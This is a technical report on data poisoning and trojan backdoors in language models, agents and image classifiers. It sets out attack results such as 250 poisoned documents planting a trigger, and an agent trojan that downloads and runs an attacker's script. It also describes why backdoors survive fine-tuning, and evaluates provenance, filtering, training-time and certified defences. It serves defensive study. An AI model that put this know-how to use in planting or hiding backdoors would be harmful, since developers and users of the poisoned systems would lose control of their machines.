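The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens. For the largest model,

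$$\frac{420{,}000}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.0000016 = 0.00016\%$$

The same documents made up 0.0035% of the 600-million-parameter model's standard 12 billion training tokens. The attack worked equally well even though the share fell by a factor of more than 20.

It is less certain why the clean text dilutes the poison so little. Souly and colleagues note that larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the extra clean data. It probably also matters that clean documents hardly ever contain a rare trigger, so they teach the model nothing that contradicts the attacker's rule.

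Reading samples by hand is very unlikely to reveal poisoning at this level. Someone who read a million randomly chosen tokens from the largest dataset, about as much text as several long novels, would have roughly a one in a thousand chance of finding a poisoned document.

To test whether the result depended on gibberish, the researchers tried a trojan that made a model switch from English to German. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a copy saved halfway through its training. Across poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%, success again depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model was trained on. The models kept writing English when the trigger was absent or replaced by a similar phrase. But the attack needed more poisoned samples when many of them arrived in the same batch, the group of examples a model processes before each update to its weights.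 Souly and colleagues suspect that learning the trojan takes a certain number of separate updates. A real attacker's documents would usually be scattered across batches, so this is unlikely to help a defender much.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, where the trojan made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a 2024 model, on poisoned examples mixed with between 1,000 and 100,000 clean ones. The attack's success rate depended largely on the number of poisoned examples, and the amount of clean data had little effect. GPT-3.5-turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public API, behaved similarly. The poisoned Llama model still refused harmful requests without the trigger and scored about the same on standard tests as one fine-tuned on clean data.

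Buying more clean letters is therefore a poor way for Harrow to offset bad ones, and a small supplier deserves as much scrutiny as a large one. A vendor that provided 1% of Harrow's 50,000 fine-tuning examples would still have provided 500.

The number 250 applies to only one behaviour and one way of writing the poison, though, so it should not be used as a safety limit. Even in that case, the true threshold lies between 100 and 250. For the customer-service agents in the previous section, it was between 80 and 100 poisoned traces. More complicated behaviour may need more examples, a question Souly and colleagues left open. They also trained no model larger than 13 billion parameters, so the claim that the number stays constant for the largest commercial models is an extrapolation.

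If one page in 750 reaches the training set, an outsider who wants 250 poisoned pages there must try to post comments on roughly 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to a million, which they consider feasible for automated posting. Their calculation includes the many pages that have no comment section, and an attacker who skipped those would need to try about 6,300. But their test comments averaged 37.5 words, while the documents in the pretraining experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, and nobody has shown that 250 short comments would plant the same trojan.

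### Whether the trojan survives later training

Developers usually fine-tune a pretrained model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests before they deploy it, and this may weaken what the model learned from the poison. When Souly and colleagues continued to pretrain their language-switching models on clean text, the attack success rate slowly fell. How fast it fell depended on how they had mixed in the poison, but they compared only three mixtures, so they drew no general rule. They say they did not test whether a trojan planted in pretraining survives realistic fine-tuning, although some later papers credit them with showing that it does.

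In a related experiment, Graf and colleagues found that much of the effect of poisoning faded after fine-tuning on clean conversations. They poisoned the training data with comments that favoured one company over a rival, then measured how often the trained model preferred the favoured company's name. Poisoning 0.1% of tokens raised this rate from 52.5% to 71.5% in a model with 1.3 billion parameters. After fine-tuning, the increase over a clean model shrank from 19 percentage points to 2.6. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the effect, while the two largest kept less than 15%. This suggests that larger models lose more of the effect during clean fine-tuning.

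*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reached the opposite result with a trojan. The attacker could add documents to the pretraining data but knew nothing about the model or the later training. The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. They then turned each model into an agent that carries out tasks by typing commands into a computer, using three more stages of training on clean data: fine-tuning on examples, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and a program checks the results. The planted behaviour was a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The attacker can rewrite the script at any time, so this one fixed command gives lasting control over the victim's machine.

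They tested two triggers. One was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to plant in something the agent reads, such as a web page or a support ticket. The other was any file path containing the company name Anthropic. A user at Anthropic could supply this trigger without noticing, by asking the agent to work on a file.

| Model size | Company name in a file path | Rare string |
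|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion parameters | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Hu and colleagues measured these success rates at the end of all training, using a looser standard than the one behind the other rates in this report. They gave the agent 32 tries at each request and counted a success if the command appeared at least once, so the 92.7% doesn't mean that the agent issued the command on nine tries out of ten. If every request were equally vulnerable, a model that issued the command on only 8% of single tries would score about 93%. Hu and colleagues argue that a deployed agent meets a trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once, which is a reasonable defence of the measure when the command takes over a machine.

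The later training did little to remove the trojan. For the largest model and the company-name trigger, the success rate was 92.0% after the first stage of fine-tuning, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third. The rate was low before fine-tuning because the model had not learned the format in which users give an agent instructions. A developer who tested only the base model for this behaviour could therefore have wrongly concluded that it was safe.

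Ordinary tests did not reveal the trojan either. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models scored 58.5% on general benchmarks, against 58.3% for a clean model. On requests without a trigger, the poisoned agents issued the command in at most 0.06% of samples, and clean agents never issued it. The company-name trigger worked just as well on file paths that had not appeared in the poison, so the models had learned the general pattern. Poison written as ordinary prose also produced a much stronger trojan than poison written as imitation conversations, so a filter for suspicious transcripts would miss the more dangerous documents.

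The result may differ from Graf and colleagues' because of the trigger. A preference between two companies has no trigger, so it can show up in many kinds of conversation, and ordinary fine-tuning has many chances to shift it. Clean fine-tuning data seldom contains a trojan's trigger, so it does little to train out the response. This explanation is plausible but untested, and the two experiments also differed in their models, training and measures of success.

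Hu and colleagues studied only fixed commands. It is unknown whether pretraining data could plant a more worrying trojan that makes an agent write subtly flawed code suited to each project. Their largest model is also far smaller than commercial ones. Success rose with size across the three sizes they tested, but this is weak evidence about what would happen in a model a hundred times larger.

The amount of poison matters more here than in the gibberish experiment. A rate of 0.1% came to about 500,000 documents. The researchers also tried 2,500 documents with the rare-string trigger. These made up 0.0005% of the training data, or about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 that sufficed for gibberish. The trojan survived, but in a much weaker form. The finished agent issued the command at least once in 32 tries on 1.4% of requests. This was a single run, and a run with twenty times as much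 poison scored only 0.8%, so the exact figure is unreliable.

An outsider probably couldn't get the larger amount, 500,000 comments, into a training set, because it would take close to 400 million attempts at a success rate of one page in 750. A company that sells pretraining text in bulk could simply include the documents in a delivery.

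## Defending a model trained on third-party data

Harrow can defend itself at every stage of training on its purchased letters. It can check where they came from and whether anyone has changed them since. It can remove letters that look poisoned, train in a way that makes a trojan harder to learn, or train many models on different parts of the letters and combine their predictions by vote. It can also inspect the finished model for a trojan.

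### Keeping a record of where the data came from

Provenance is a verifiable record of where data came from and whether it has changed since. The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI give advice on keeping this record in *AI Data Security* (2025), written with counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. In its announcement, *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), CISA encourages defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review the guide.

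The agencies want each organisation to keep a fixed copy of its data and a log of every change. When the letters arrive, Harrow computes their hash and signs the dataset. If an employee later corrects a reply, Harrow logs the corrected version as a new entry with that employee's signature and keeps the old one. Nobody can change earlier entries unnoticed. Before each training run, a program verifies the stored data. If the check fails, Harrow stops the run and looks for the change.

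A matching hash proves that a file is identical to the one originally hashed, but not that the original was clean. Suppose an annotator at the vendor slips 500 poisoned replies into the dataset in February, and the vendor hashes and signs it in March. Harrow's check in April will pass, because the vendor hashed the poisoned file. If someone instead adds the same replies on Harrow's server in May, a later check will fail. The hash must also reach Harrow by a route the attacker can't alter, or the attacker can replace both the data and the hash.

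The check can also reject harmless data. If a website compresses its images more tightly, their hashes all change. A developer who follows the agencies' advice to discard whatever fails the check then loses those images along with any that an attacker has swapped.

Provenance records remain useful after someone discovers a problem. If Harrow learns that one subcontractor was dishonest, it can remove everything that subcontractor supplied and retrain the model. Without the records, it would have to either guess which letters to remove or discard the whole purchase.

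The agencies also suggest that buyers ask suppliers to certify that their data contains no known compromised material, though even an honest supplier may not know that its data is compromised.

Hashes suit collections such as LAION-400M, where a curator saw each image before listing its address. They would have stopped most of the tampering through lapsed domains that Carlini and colleagues studied, except on domains that changed hands before the curator's first visit. Hashes are much less useful for the crawled web pages that make up most pretraining data because, as the NSA, CISA and FBI acknowledge, nobody approved an original version to hash.

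For crawled data, the agencies recommend looking for consensus, for example by trusting a caption only if many websites pair it with the same image. This is hard to apply to text because much useful writing appears on only one page, and an attacker can fake consensus by posting automated comments on thousands of pages. The agencies advise organisations not to use crawled data for now if they can't check it. They describe filtering by companies that build large general-purpose models as "a best-effort endeavor" and prescribe no particular method.

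Their advice to add clean data until it outnumbers the poisoned examples, so that the model "forgets" them, now looks doubtful. Souly and colleagues reported later in 2025 that the amount of clean data made little difference to whether a model learned a trojan.

### Filtering out poisoned examples

If the data was poisoned before anyone hashed it, defenders have to examine the examples themselves to find the poison. People miss well-hidden triggers, so some filters use a neural network's representations of the examples instead. A representation is a list of numbers that a late layer of the network produces for each input, describing the features the network uses to choose a label.

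Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, proposed a filter that works as follows:

1. Train a network on the whole suspect dataset. If the data contains a trojan, the network will probably learn it.
2. Take all the examples with one label, such as every image labelled "bird", and record the representation $R(x_i)$ of each.
3. Compute the average representation $\bar{R}$ and subtract it from each one. This step is called centring.
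4. Arrange the centred representations as the rows of a matrix and find its top singular vector $v$, the direction in which the examples vary most.
5. Score each example by the square of its distance from the average along that direction: $\tau_i = \big((R(x_i)-\bar{R})\cdot v\big)^2$.
6. Remove the examples with the highest scores. A developer who thinks a class contains at most 250 poisoned examples removes 375, which leaves a margin for error.
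7. Do the same for every other label, then train a new network from scratch on the remaining data.

The filter works because a trojaned network relies on the mark. A network that uses a mark to classify images as "bird" represents that mark strongly, so poisoned aeroplanes labelled "bird" lie together in its representation, away from the real birds. In one of Tran and colleagues' tests, adding such aeroplanes moved the average representation by only 6.2, against a length of about 79, but raised the top singular value, which measures the spread along $v$, from 1,194 to 1,613. When they applied the same calculation to the raw images, the signal was too weak to detect.

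The tests used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. In each test, one class also contained 250 or 500 mislabelled images, each with a small mark. The filter removed every poisoned image in 9 of the 16 main tests. In the worst test it left 57 of 250, though the trojan was fairly weak even before filtering. After retraining, the attack success rate was always within one percentage point of the rate for a network trained without the poisoned images.

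Most of the images the filter removes are clean. It takes 375 from each of ten classes, or 3,750 in total, of which at most 250 are poisoned. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed at about 92% to 93%, but filtering could do more harm to a dataset with rare and important cases, since unusual examples tend to score highly. The developer must also guess how many examples are poisoned. With a guess of 100, the filter would remove 150 images from each class and leave at least 100 of the 250 poisoned images in place.

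Tran and colleagues also proved when the two groups are far enough apart for the filter to work. Let $\mu_D$ and $\mu_W$ be the average representations of the clean and poisoned examples, $\sigma^2$ an upper limit on how much either group varies in any direction, and $\varepsilon$ the poisoned share of the class. The filter can separate them if

$$\|\mu_D-\mu_W\|^2 \;\geq\; \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

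With 5% poison, the averages must be about 11 standard deviations apart, and with 1%, about 24. With 0.00016%, the share that was enough to attack the largest model Souly and colleagues trained, they would have to be about 1,900 apart. Tran and colleagues call the constant somewhat arbitrary, and the filter can succeed even when the condition fails, so these distances are only a guide, but they show why a few poisoned examples in a huge dataset are so hard to find this way.

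The filter fails against attacks whose poisoned examples have representations close to those of clean ones. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), the filter found none of the poisoned images in most tests, even though the researchers specified which class to search.

Activation clustering uses the same representations. It reduces each one to a few numbers, splits each class into two clusters and checks whether the split looks suspicious, for example because one cluster is much smaller than the other. The developer doesn't need to estimate the number of poisoned examples in advance. However, a clean class can also split, such as a "pets" class that contains cats and dogs. Tran and colleagues tested spectral signatures on this mixture, and the filter still left at most six poisoned images in any test. Like spectral signatures, clustering can't separate groups that overlap.

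Both filters compare examples that share a label, so they are easiest to apply to classifiers. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies spectral signatures to models that process computer code, but still computes a separate average for each label. Every attack it tested reached a 100% success rate, even with only 1% of the data poisoned. Harrow could sort its letters by type of claim and filter each group, but the poisoned replies might not stand out.

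Pretraining text has no class labels. The procedure would also require training a model on the poisoned text, filtering the text, and training again, which is a heavy burden when one run takes months. A developer could filter with a smaller model, but it may represent the poison differently from the large one. Graf and colleagues' test with planted comments showed that ordinary quality filters are not a substitute.

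### Training so that the trojan does not form

Some defences leave the poisoned examples in the dataset and change how the network learns from them. The simplest approach limits how much any one example can change the model. For each example, training computes a gradient, a list of the small changes to the parameters that would reduce the loss on that example. Normally, training averages the gradients of a batch and applies the result. To limit the influence of unusual examples, the developer first clips the gradients, shortening any that exceed a fixed length, and then adds random noise to the average to hide each example's remaining effect.

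The combination of clipping and noise comes from differential privacy, a way of limiting what a model reveals about any one training example. NSA, CISA and FBI list it as a privacy measure and warn that it can reduce accuracy. It also protects against poisoning, but only when very few examples are poisoned. In the simplest version of the guarantee, adding one example can change the probability of any outcome of training by a factor of at most $e^{b}$, where $b$ is the privacy budget. Adding $m$ examples can change it by a factor of at most $e^{mb}$. If $b$ is 0.1, one poisoned example can raise the probability of a trojan by at most about 11%, and ten can almost triple it. For 250 examples the limit is $e^{25}$, or about 70 billion, which is too high to offer any useful protection. Clipping and noise may protect a model better in practice than this worst-case guarantee implies, but an attacker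 can respond by adding more poisoned examples.

Poisoned examples also reinforce one another. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* that images with the same trigger and label push the parameters in a consistent direction, while the gradients of varied clean images partly cancel out. Clipping limits the size of each gradient but doesn't change its direction, so the gradients of poisoned examples still add up.

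This consistency also makes a trojan quick to learn, and other defences use that to find it. Anti-Backdoor Learning, a method from 2021, sets aside the examples whose loss falls fastest during the first stage of training and later trains the network to unlearn them as suspected poison. Its assumption fails when an attacker uses a trigger that takes longer to learn. The method also fails on clean data, because it always flags some examples, and honest ones can be easy to learn too. When Zhu and colleagues ran it on a clean copy of CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 91.2% to 70.4%.

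Zhu and colleagues' own method, published in August 2026, gives the trojan an easier place to form. Before training, the developer adds a short side branch that connects the network's input directly to the final classifier. For ResNet-18, a standard image network with 18 layers, the branch has only three blocks. A branch this small can't learn much about what a cat looks like, but it can quickly learn to associate a certain mark with a certain label. After training, the developer deletes the branch in the hope of removing the trojan with it.

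During training, the prediction combines the outputs of the main network and the branch:

$$P(x) = w_o P_o(x) + w_h P_h(x), \qquad w_o = \frac{E_o}{E_o+E_h}, \quad w_h = \frac{E_h}{E_o+E_h}$$

$P_o$ and $P_h$ are the predictions of the main network and the branch, and $E_o$ and $E_h$ are their entropies, which measure how uncertain each prediction is. Whichever of the two is less certain gets more weight. For example, if the branch has learned an easy clean image, the main network can still learn it.

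Without further constraints, however, the main network would eventually learn the trojan too. Zhu and colleagues therefore add four terms to the loss. Two push the branch and the main network towards different representations and different predictions, one keeps the branch on the course it took in the previous pass through the data, and one keeps each part away from the course the other took. In a test with five attacks, the average success rate fell from 90.8% without these terms to 0.5% with all four.

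The developer needs no clean reference data for this, and the experiments closely match the third-party data scenario. The table gives results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The first two rows show averages over ten attacks. "Dynamic" is an attack whose trigger varies from image to image.

| | No defence | Anti-Backdoor Learning | Decoy shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign accuracy | 94.50% | 83.65% | 93.44% |
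| Attack success rate | 94.54% | 28.22% | 0.44% |
| Success rate of BadNets | 100% | 0.70% | 0% |
| Success rate of Dynamic | 95.18% | 94.21% | 0.76% |

The decoy's inventors ran all these tests, and competing methods rarely perform at their best in such comparisons. Even so, the decoy's results are strong, including on larger sets of images. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it cut the average success rate of five attacks from 96.2% to 0.01%. On a smaller network, training took 1,332 seconds with the decoy and 1,052 without it, while the six other defences Zhu and colleagues timed took between 2,159 and 13,691 seconds.

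They also tested three attackers who knew about the defence and designed their triggers to get around it. The highest success rate was 1.9%. The attackers had prepared their triggers on their own model, and the triggers worked less well on a network the defender trained from scratch.

The loss in accuracy was uneven across classes, which the average doesn't show. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on aeroplanes, the attacker's target class, fell to 84.4%, compared with 90.8% for a network trained on clean data. Accuracy on the other classes changed much less.

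A more serious problem is that the defence depends on settings that a real developer can't test. For two attacks with complicated triggers, including Dynamic, making the branch one block shorter or longer brought the attack success rate back to between 65% and 86%. The loss also has a weight that controls how strongly the two parts' predictions must differ. The value that worked on CIFAR-10 failed on a set of German traffic signs, where Zhu and colleagues had to start with twice that value. They could choose the right settings because they knew the triggers. A developer who doesn't know them would get little warning from benign accuracy, which differed by only about a percentage point between the dangerous branch sizes and the recommended one.

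All of Zhu and colleagues' experiments used images. They describe earlier work from 2023 that trapped trojans in the shallow layers of a language model during fine-tuning. Defending a model in that setting is easier when the base model is clean, because it already handles ordinary text well and poisoned examples stand out from the start. Harrow would be in this position if it could be sure its base model was clean.

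Pretraining is harder to defend because the model has learned nothing yet. It also typically trains on most documents only once or a few times, so the developer has little opportunity to see which documents' loss falls fastest. Even if the developer could see this, learning speed alone would flag a lot of harmless text, because models also learn licence notices and other standard phrases quickly.

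### Certified defences

The defences so far have worked against the attacks that researchers tried. A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within a stated limit, including one that nobody has invented yet, can change a particular answer.

Levine and Feizi (2020) base their proof in *Deep Partition Aggregation* on splitting the data. A hash function assigns each training example to one of $k$ parts based only on the example's content, so adding a poisoned example can't move any other example to a different part. The developer deterministically trains a separate model on each part. All $k$ models then vote on the label of each input, and the label with the most votes is the prediction.

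Suppose Harrow wants a classifier that marks claims as "routine" or "investigate". It splits its data into 210 parts and trains a model on each. For one claim, 150 models vote "routine" and 60 vote "investigate". An added poisoned letter lands in exactly one part, so it can change at most one model's vote. Each vote switched from "routine" to "investigate" narrows the gap of 90 by two. After 44 poisoned letters, the count is at worst 106 to 104, and the result is still "routine". A 45th could tie the vote at 105 to 105, and the result would then depend on the rule for ties.

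In general, the number of changes that can't alter the answer is

$$\left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2 - t}{2} \right\rfloor$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the votes for the winner and the runner-up, and $t$ is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 otherwise. The brackets mean rounding down. Here (150 − 60 − 1)/2 = 44.5, which gives 44. Adding or deleting an example counts as one change. Altering one counts as two, because it removes the old version from one part and puts the new version in what may be another. The same margin therefore covers 44 added letters but only 22 altered ones.

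Harrow can calculate this margin from the data it holds, without knowing whether anyone has poisoned it. If that data differs from the clean version by at most 44 changes, training on the clean version would have given the same answer.

The proof covers trojans as well as poisoning without a trigger. If the margin is large enough, the models are guaranteed to give a claim containing a trigger the same answer they would have given if trained on clean data. This helps only if the trigger wouldn't have fooled a clean system (Wang and Feizi, 2023, *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*), so the guarantee doesn't cover adversarial examples.

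#### What the guarantee costs

Each model is trained on only a fraction of the data, so it is less accurate. Voting recovers some of the lost accuracy, and more models allow larger margins, but only while each model still learns something useful. Levine and Feizi's results show how much this depends on the task. The last column gives the number of changes against which at least half of the test images were certified and also classified correctly.

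| Dataset and training examples | Models | Accuracy of a single model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits (60,000) | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST digits (60,000) | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| German traffic signs (39,209) | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| German traffic signs (39,209) | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs (50,000) | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
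| CIFAR-10 photographs (50,000) | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |

A model can learn something from 20 images of digits because digits are simple. Photographs are too complex for that, and 50 models reached only 70.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where an ordinary network scores above 92%. The developer accepts this lower accuracy in order to rule out interference from nine added images.

The guarantee covers only a small number of changes, so an attacker can easily exceed its limit. The digit supplier in the opening section altered 600 images, which counts as 1,200 changes, more than twice what the best result in the table covers. The trojan might still fail, but the proof no longer guarantees that it will. Wang and Feizi report that splitting the data also makes attacks harder in practice.

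Training many models takes less computing time than it might seem. Each of the 1,200 digit models took about 20 seconds to train, or 6.6 hours in total on one graphics processor, and many can be trained at the same time. Wang and Feizi also made the models smaller, reasoning that a model with less to learn needs less capacity. Training 16 of these smaller models on 1.28 million small photographs in 1,000 classes took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for one full-sized model.

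The extra computation comes when the system is in use, because every input goes through every model. With 16 models, classifying 50,000 images took about six to eight times as long as with one, depending on the batch size. A vote among 16 models can also never guarantee an answer against more than eight changes to the training set, which has over a million images.

Wang and Feizi estimate how many models a dataset can support by dividing its size by the number of examples needed to learn the task. If Harrow's classifier needed 1,000 letters to reach acceptable accuracy, its 50,000 letters would support about 50 models and a guarantee against at most 25 changes. Harrow would need at least 1,000 models, each trained on 50 letters, to guard against a vendor that supplied 500 poisoned letters, and almost all of them would have to agree.

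*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) obtains larger guarantees by using each example to train several of the voting models, according to a fixed plan. But *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that both this scheme and the earlier one are already within a constant factor of the best possible, provided the models learn from as few examples as possible. If the conjecture is right, most further progress has to come from models that need less data rather than from better ways of voting.

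#### Using what is known about the suppliers

A developer who trusts the inputs but not the labels can get a much better guarantee. Levine and Feizi train each model on all the images without labels, then give it a separate share of the labels. On CIFAR-10, 1,000 such models reached 89.0% accuracy, and the guarantee for half of the test images held against up to 392 false training labels. The method would suit a company that takes its own photographs and pays another firm to label them. A dishonest labeller can't stamp a mark on a photograph but can mislabel every car with racing stripes, and the guarantee covers that attack. It doesn't hold if the attacker can also alter the images, because every model learns from all of them.

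The developer can also split the data by when it was collected instead of at random. Wang and Feizi describe this variant, which limits an attacker who was active only briefly. Grouping by supplier should work the same way. If all of one supplier's data went to a single model, a dishonest supplier could change only one vote, however much poison it delivered. The developer would need many suppliers and reliable records of who supplied what, or one attacker could pose as several. Harrow would gain little from this grouping because it bought 40,000 of its 50,000 letters from one vendor.

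The NSA, CISA and the FBI also recommend combining several models, since poisoned data may affect only some of them. This helps only if the models were trained on different data. Ten models trained on the same poisoned data would probably all learn the trojan, so a vote among them would not block it.

#### Language models

These guarantees all concern classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels. A language model generates text, and two models can give equally good answers in different words, so it isn't obvious how to count their votes. The models could vote on each next word, but every model would have to run for every word.

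The models would also be very small. To guarantee a result against 250 added documents, a developer would need at least 500 models, even if they all gave the same answer. The largest training set that Souly and colleagues used had 260 billion tokens, so splitting it among 500 models would give each one 520 million tokens. At their ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 26 million parameters, whereas the full set is enough for a single model with 13 billion.

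## Third-party compute: what a training provider can do

Suppose Harrow wants to train the classifier that marks claims as "routine" or "investigate" but has no suitable machines. It sends a managed training service 50,000 thoroughly checked letters, a description of the network and a training schedule, and the service returns a file of weights. A dishonest service is a training-level attacker, meaning one that runs the training and can change both the data and the schedule.

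The service can add any number of poisoned letters to its copy of the data. It can also change the loss so that each of them counts a hundred times as much as an ordinary letter, choose when the network sees them, or adjust the learning rate until the network learns the trojan. It doesn't need to disguise the poisoned letters, since nobody outside the service will see them. Before delivering the model, it can measure the benign accuracy and the attack success rate, and start again if either is too low.

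Gu, Liu and colleagues first demonstrated this attack in *BadNets*. Like Li and colleagues, they assume the provider keeps to the client's architecture. The client tests the network on validation data that the provider never sees, and accepts it only if its accuracy reaches a target. That target might come from a contract or a simpler model the client trained itself. Within these limits, the provider can do anything, including setting weights by hand.

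Cleaning its letters again would not help Harrow, because the poisoned ones exist only on the service's machines. If it ran a spectral filter on its own copy, it would delete some unusual but clean letters and leave the trojan in place. A matching hash would prove that Harrow's copy is unchanged, but not that the service trained on it. The certified voting schemes also fail if one service trains all the models, because their proofs hold only if each model is trained honestly on its part of the data. Harrow can still use its clean letters to test or repair the returned model.

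### The BadNets experiments

If a provider could change the architecture, it could place a small trigger detector beside the honest network and add a layer that switches the output when the detector fires. Gu and colleagues ruled this out as too visible and asked whether changing only the weights of the client's own network could have the same effect.

BadNets first tested the attack on MNIST digits, using a standard network that reached 99.5% accuracy when trained on clean data. The trigger was a single bright pixel, or a small pattern of them, in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in ordinary digits. The attacker added copies of training images with the trigger stamped on them and false labels, then retrained the network.

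They used the single pixel to try all 90 ways of making the network classify one digit as another. The error rate on clean images stayed between 0.45% and 0.67%, compared with 0.5% for the honestly trained network, and the attack success rate was at least 99.91%. They also tried to make the network classify every stamped digit as the next one up, which worked on 99.4% of stamped images without increasing the error rate on clean ones.

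In some of these attacks, training did not converge until the researchers changed the learning rate or the batch size. A data supplier could not have made these changes, so it may not be able to match some of the success rates. Gu and colleagues also poisoned a large share of the training set by later standards. The smallest share they compared was 10%, and larger shares increased the error on clean images. A provider can use any amount of poison, but too much would make the model fail the client's accuracy test.

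The second set of experiments used a system that finds and classifies traffic signs in photographs. The researchers trained it on 8,612 images of American signs in three classes: stop, speed limit and warning. The trigger was a sticker about the size of a Post-it note, and the attacker wanted the system to classify any stop sign with the sticker on it as a speed-limit sign.

| Network | Accuracy on clean signs | Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs | Stop signs with sticker read as speed limit |
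|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
| Trojan, yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Trojan, picture of a bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Trojan, picture of a flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

Gu and colleagues say in their introduction that accuracy on clean images fell by less than 1%, but it fell by 2.9 percentage points when the network was trained with the bomb sticker as the trigger. Accuracy on speed-limit signs, the attacker's target class, fell with all three stickers, by up to 12 points. A client with an honestly trained network for comparison might notice this, but clients usually outsource training because they can't easily train such a network themselves.

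The researchers also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The trojaned network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This was only one photograph, but it showed that the trigger could work outside the dataset.

### Whether the trojan survived a new task

Gu and colleagues then tested what happens when someone adapts a trojaned network to a related task. They retrained the network, which had learned American signs, on clean images of Swedish signs in five classes. As many tutorials recommended, they kept the convolutional layers, which detect visual features, and retrained only the fully connected layers, which turn those features into a label.

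The Swedish network made from the trojaned original scored 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on signs with the sticker, a drop of 13.3 points. The one made from an untampered original scored 72.7% and 70.2%, a drop of 2.5 points, because the sticker covers part of the sign. The trojan therefore carried over to the Swedish network, but only as a loss of accuracy.

The paper's abstract reports a larger drop of 25%, which required the attacker to strengthen the trojan by editing weights by hand before releasing the American network. Accuracy on Swedish signs with the sticker then fell to 45.1%, but accuracy on clean signs also fell, to 68.3%.

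The retraining method favoured the attacker because the user left the last convolutional layer unchanged, and in the American network that layer had groups of neurons that responded only to the sticker. Retraining every layer would have been a harder test of the attack. However, the agents that Boisvert and colleagues tested more recently kept their trojans through fine-tuning on clean data.

### What it means for a trojan to be undetectable

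BadNets showed that a trojan can pass an accuracy test. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked whether a trojan could pass every test that a client could feasibly run. Their example is a bank that hires a company to train a loan classifier. The company keeps a secret key, which it can use to adjust any application slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the requested amount, so that the classifier approves it. The company then sells this service to applicants.

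Their definition compares two training procedures, one honest and one that plants a trojan. Let $h$ be a classifier from the honest procedure and $\tilde{h}$ one from the dishonest procedure. A test $A$ examines a classifier and outputs 1 if it suspects a trojan. The trojan is undetectable if every test that runs in a reasonable time satisfies

$$\big|\Pr[A(h)=1]-\Pr[A(\tilde{h})=1]\big| \;\leq\; n^{-\omega(1)}$$

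Here $n$ is a security parameter, like the length of a cryptographic key. The right-hand side shrinks faster than $1/n$, $1/n^2$ or any other fixed power of $1/n$ as $n$ grows. "Reasonable time" means the test's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$. A test that flags 3% of honest models would therefore flag almost exactly 3% of trojaned ones, which makes it useless for detecting trojans.

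A tester with query access can submit inputs and see the answers. Access to the weights also lets the tester read the complete network. A guarantee that the backdoor is undetectable even with the weights is much stronger, and Goldwasser and colleagues proved it only for narrow kinds of model.

| Models covered | What the tester can see | Unproven assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Any classifier | Answers to queries | One-way functions exist (easy to compute, hard to reverse) |
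| Random Fourier features | The weights and the training data | Certain lattice problems are hard, even for quantum computers |
| Networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units | The weights and the training data | Sparse PCA is hard |

Most cryptographers believe these assumptions, but nobody has proved them. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and lattice problems involve finding short distances within it. Sparse PCA involves finding a faint pattern that affects only a few of many noisy measurements. A ReLU unit is a neuron that outputs zero when its input is negative.

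#### A trojan hidden behind a signature

The result for query access uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check with a public key. The provider adds a signature checker to the classifier. If part of an input is a valid signature for the rest, the checker outputs the answer the attacker chose. Otherwise the original classifier runs.

A client would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the two models differ. Even seeing many triggered inputs wouldn't help the client create a new one. But a client who reads the weights may be able to see the checker, because Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide it in this construction.

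#### A trojan hidden in random numbers

The random Fourier features result is more surprising because the provider follows the training algorithm exactly and uses the client's data. The classifier has the form

$$h(x)=\operatorname{sgn}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\big)\Big)$$

where $x$ is the input, written as a list of numbers. The function sgn returns the sign of the sum, which decides between the two classes. Each $g_i$ is a list of random numbers from a normal distribution, and $\langle g_i,x\rangle$ means multiplying the matching entries of the two lists and adding the results. The algorithm draws each $g_i$ and the offset $b_i$ once and leaves them alone. It trains only the weights $w_i$.

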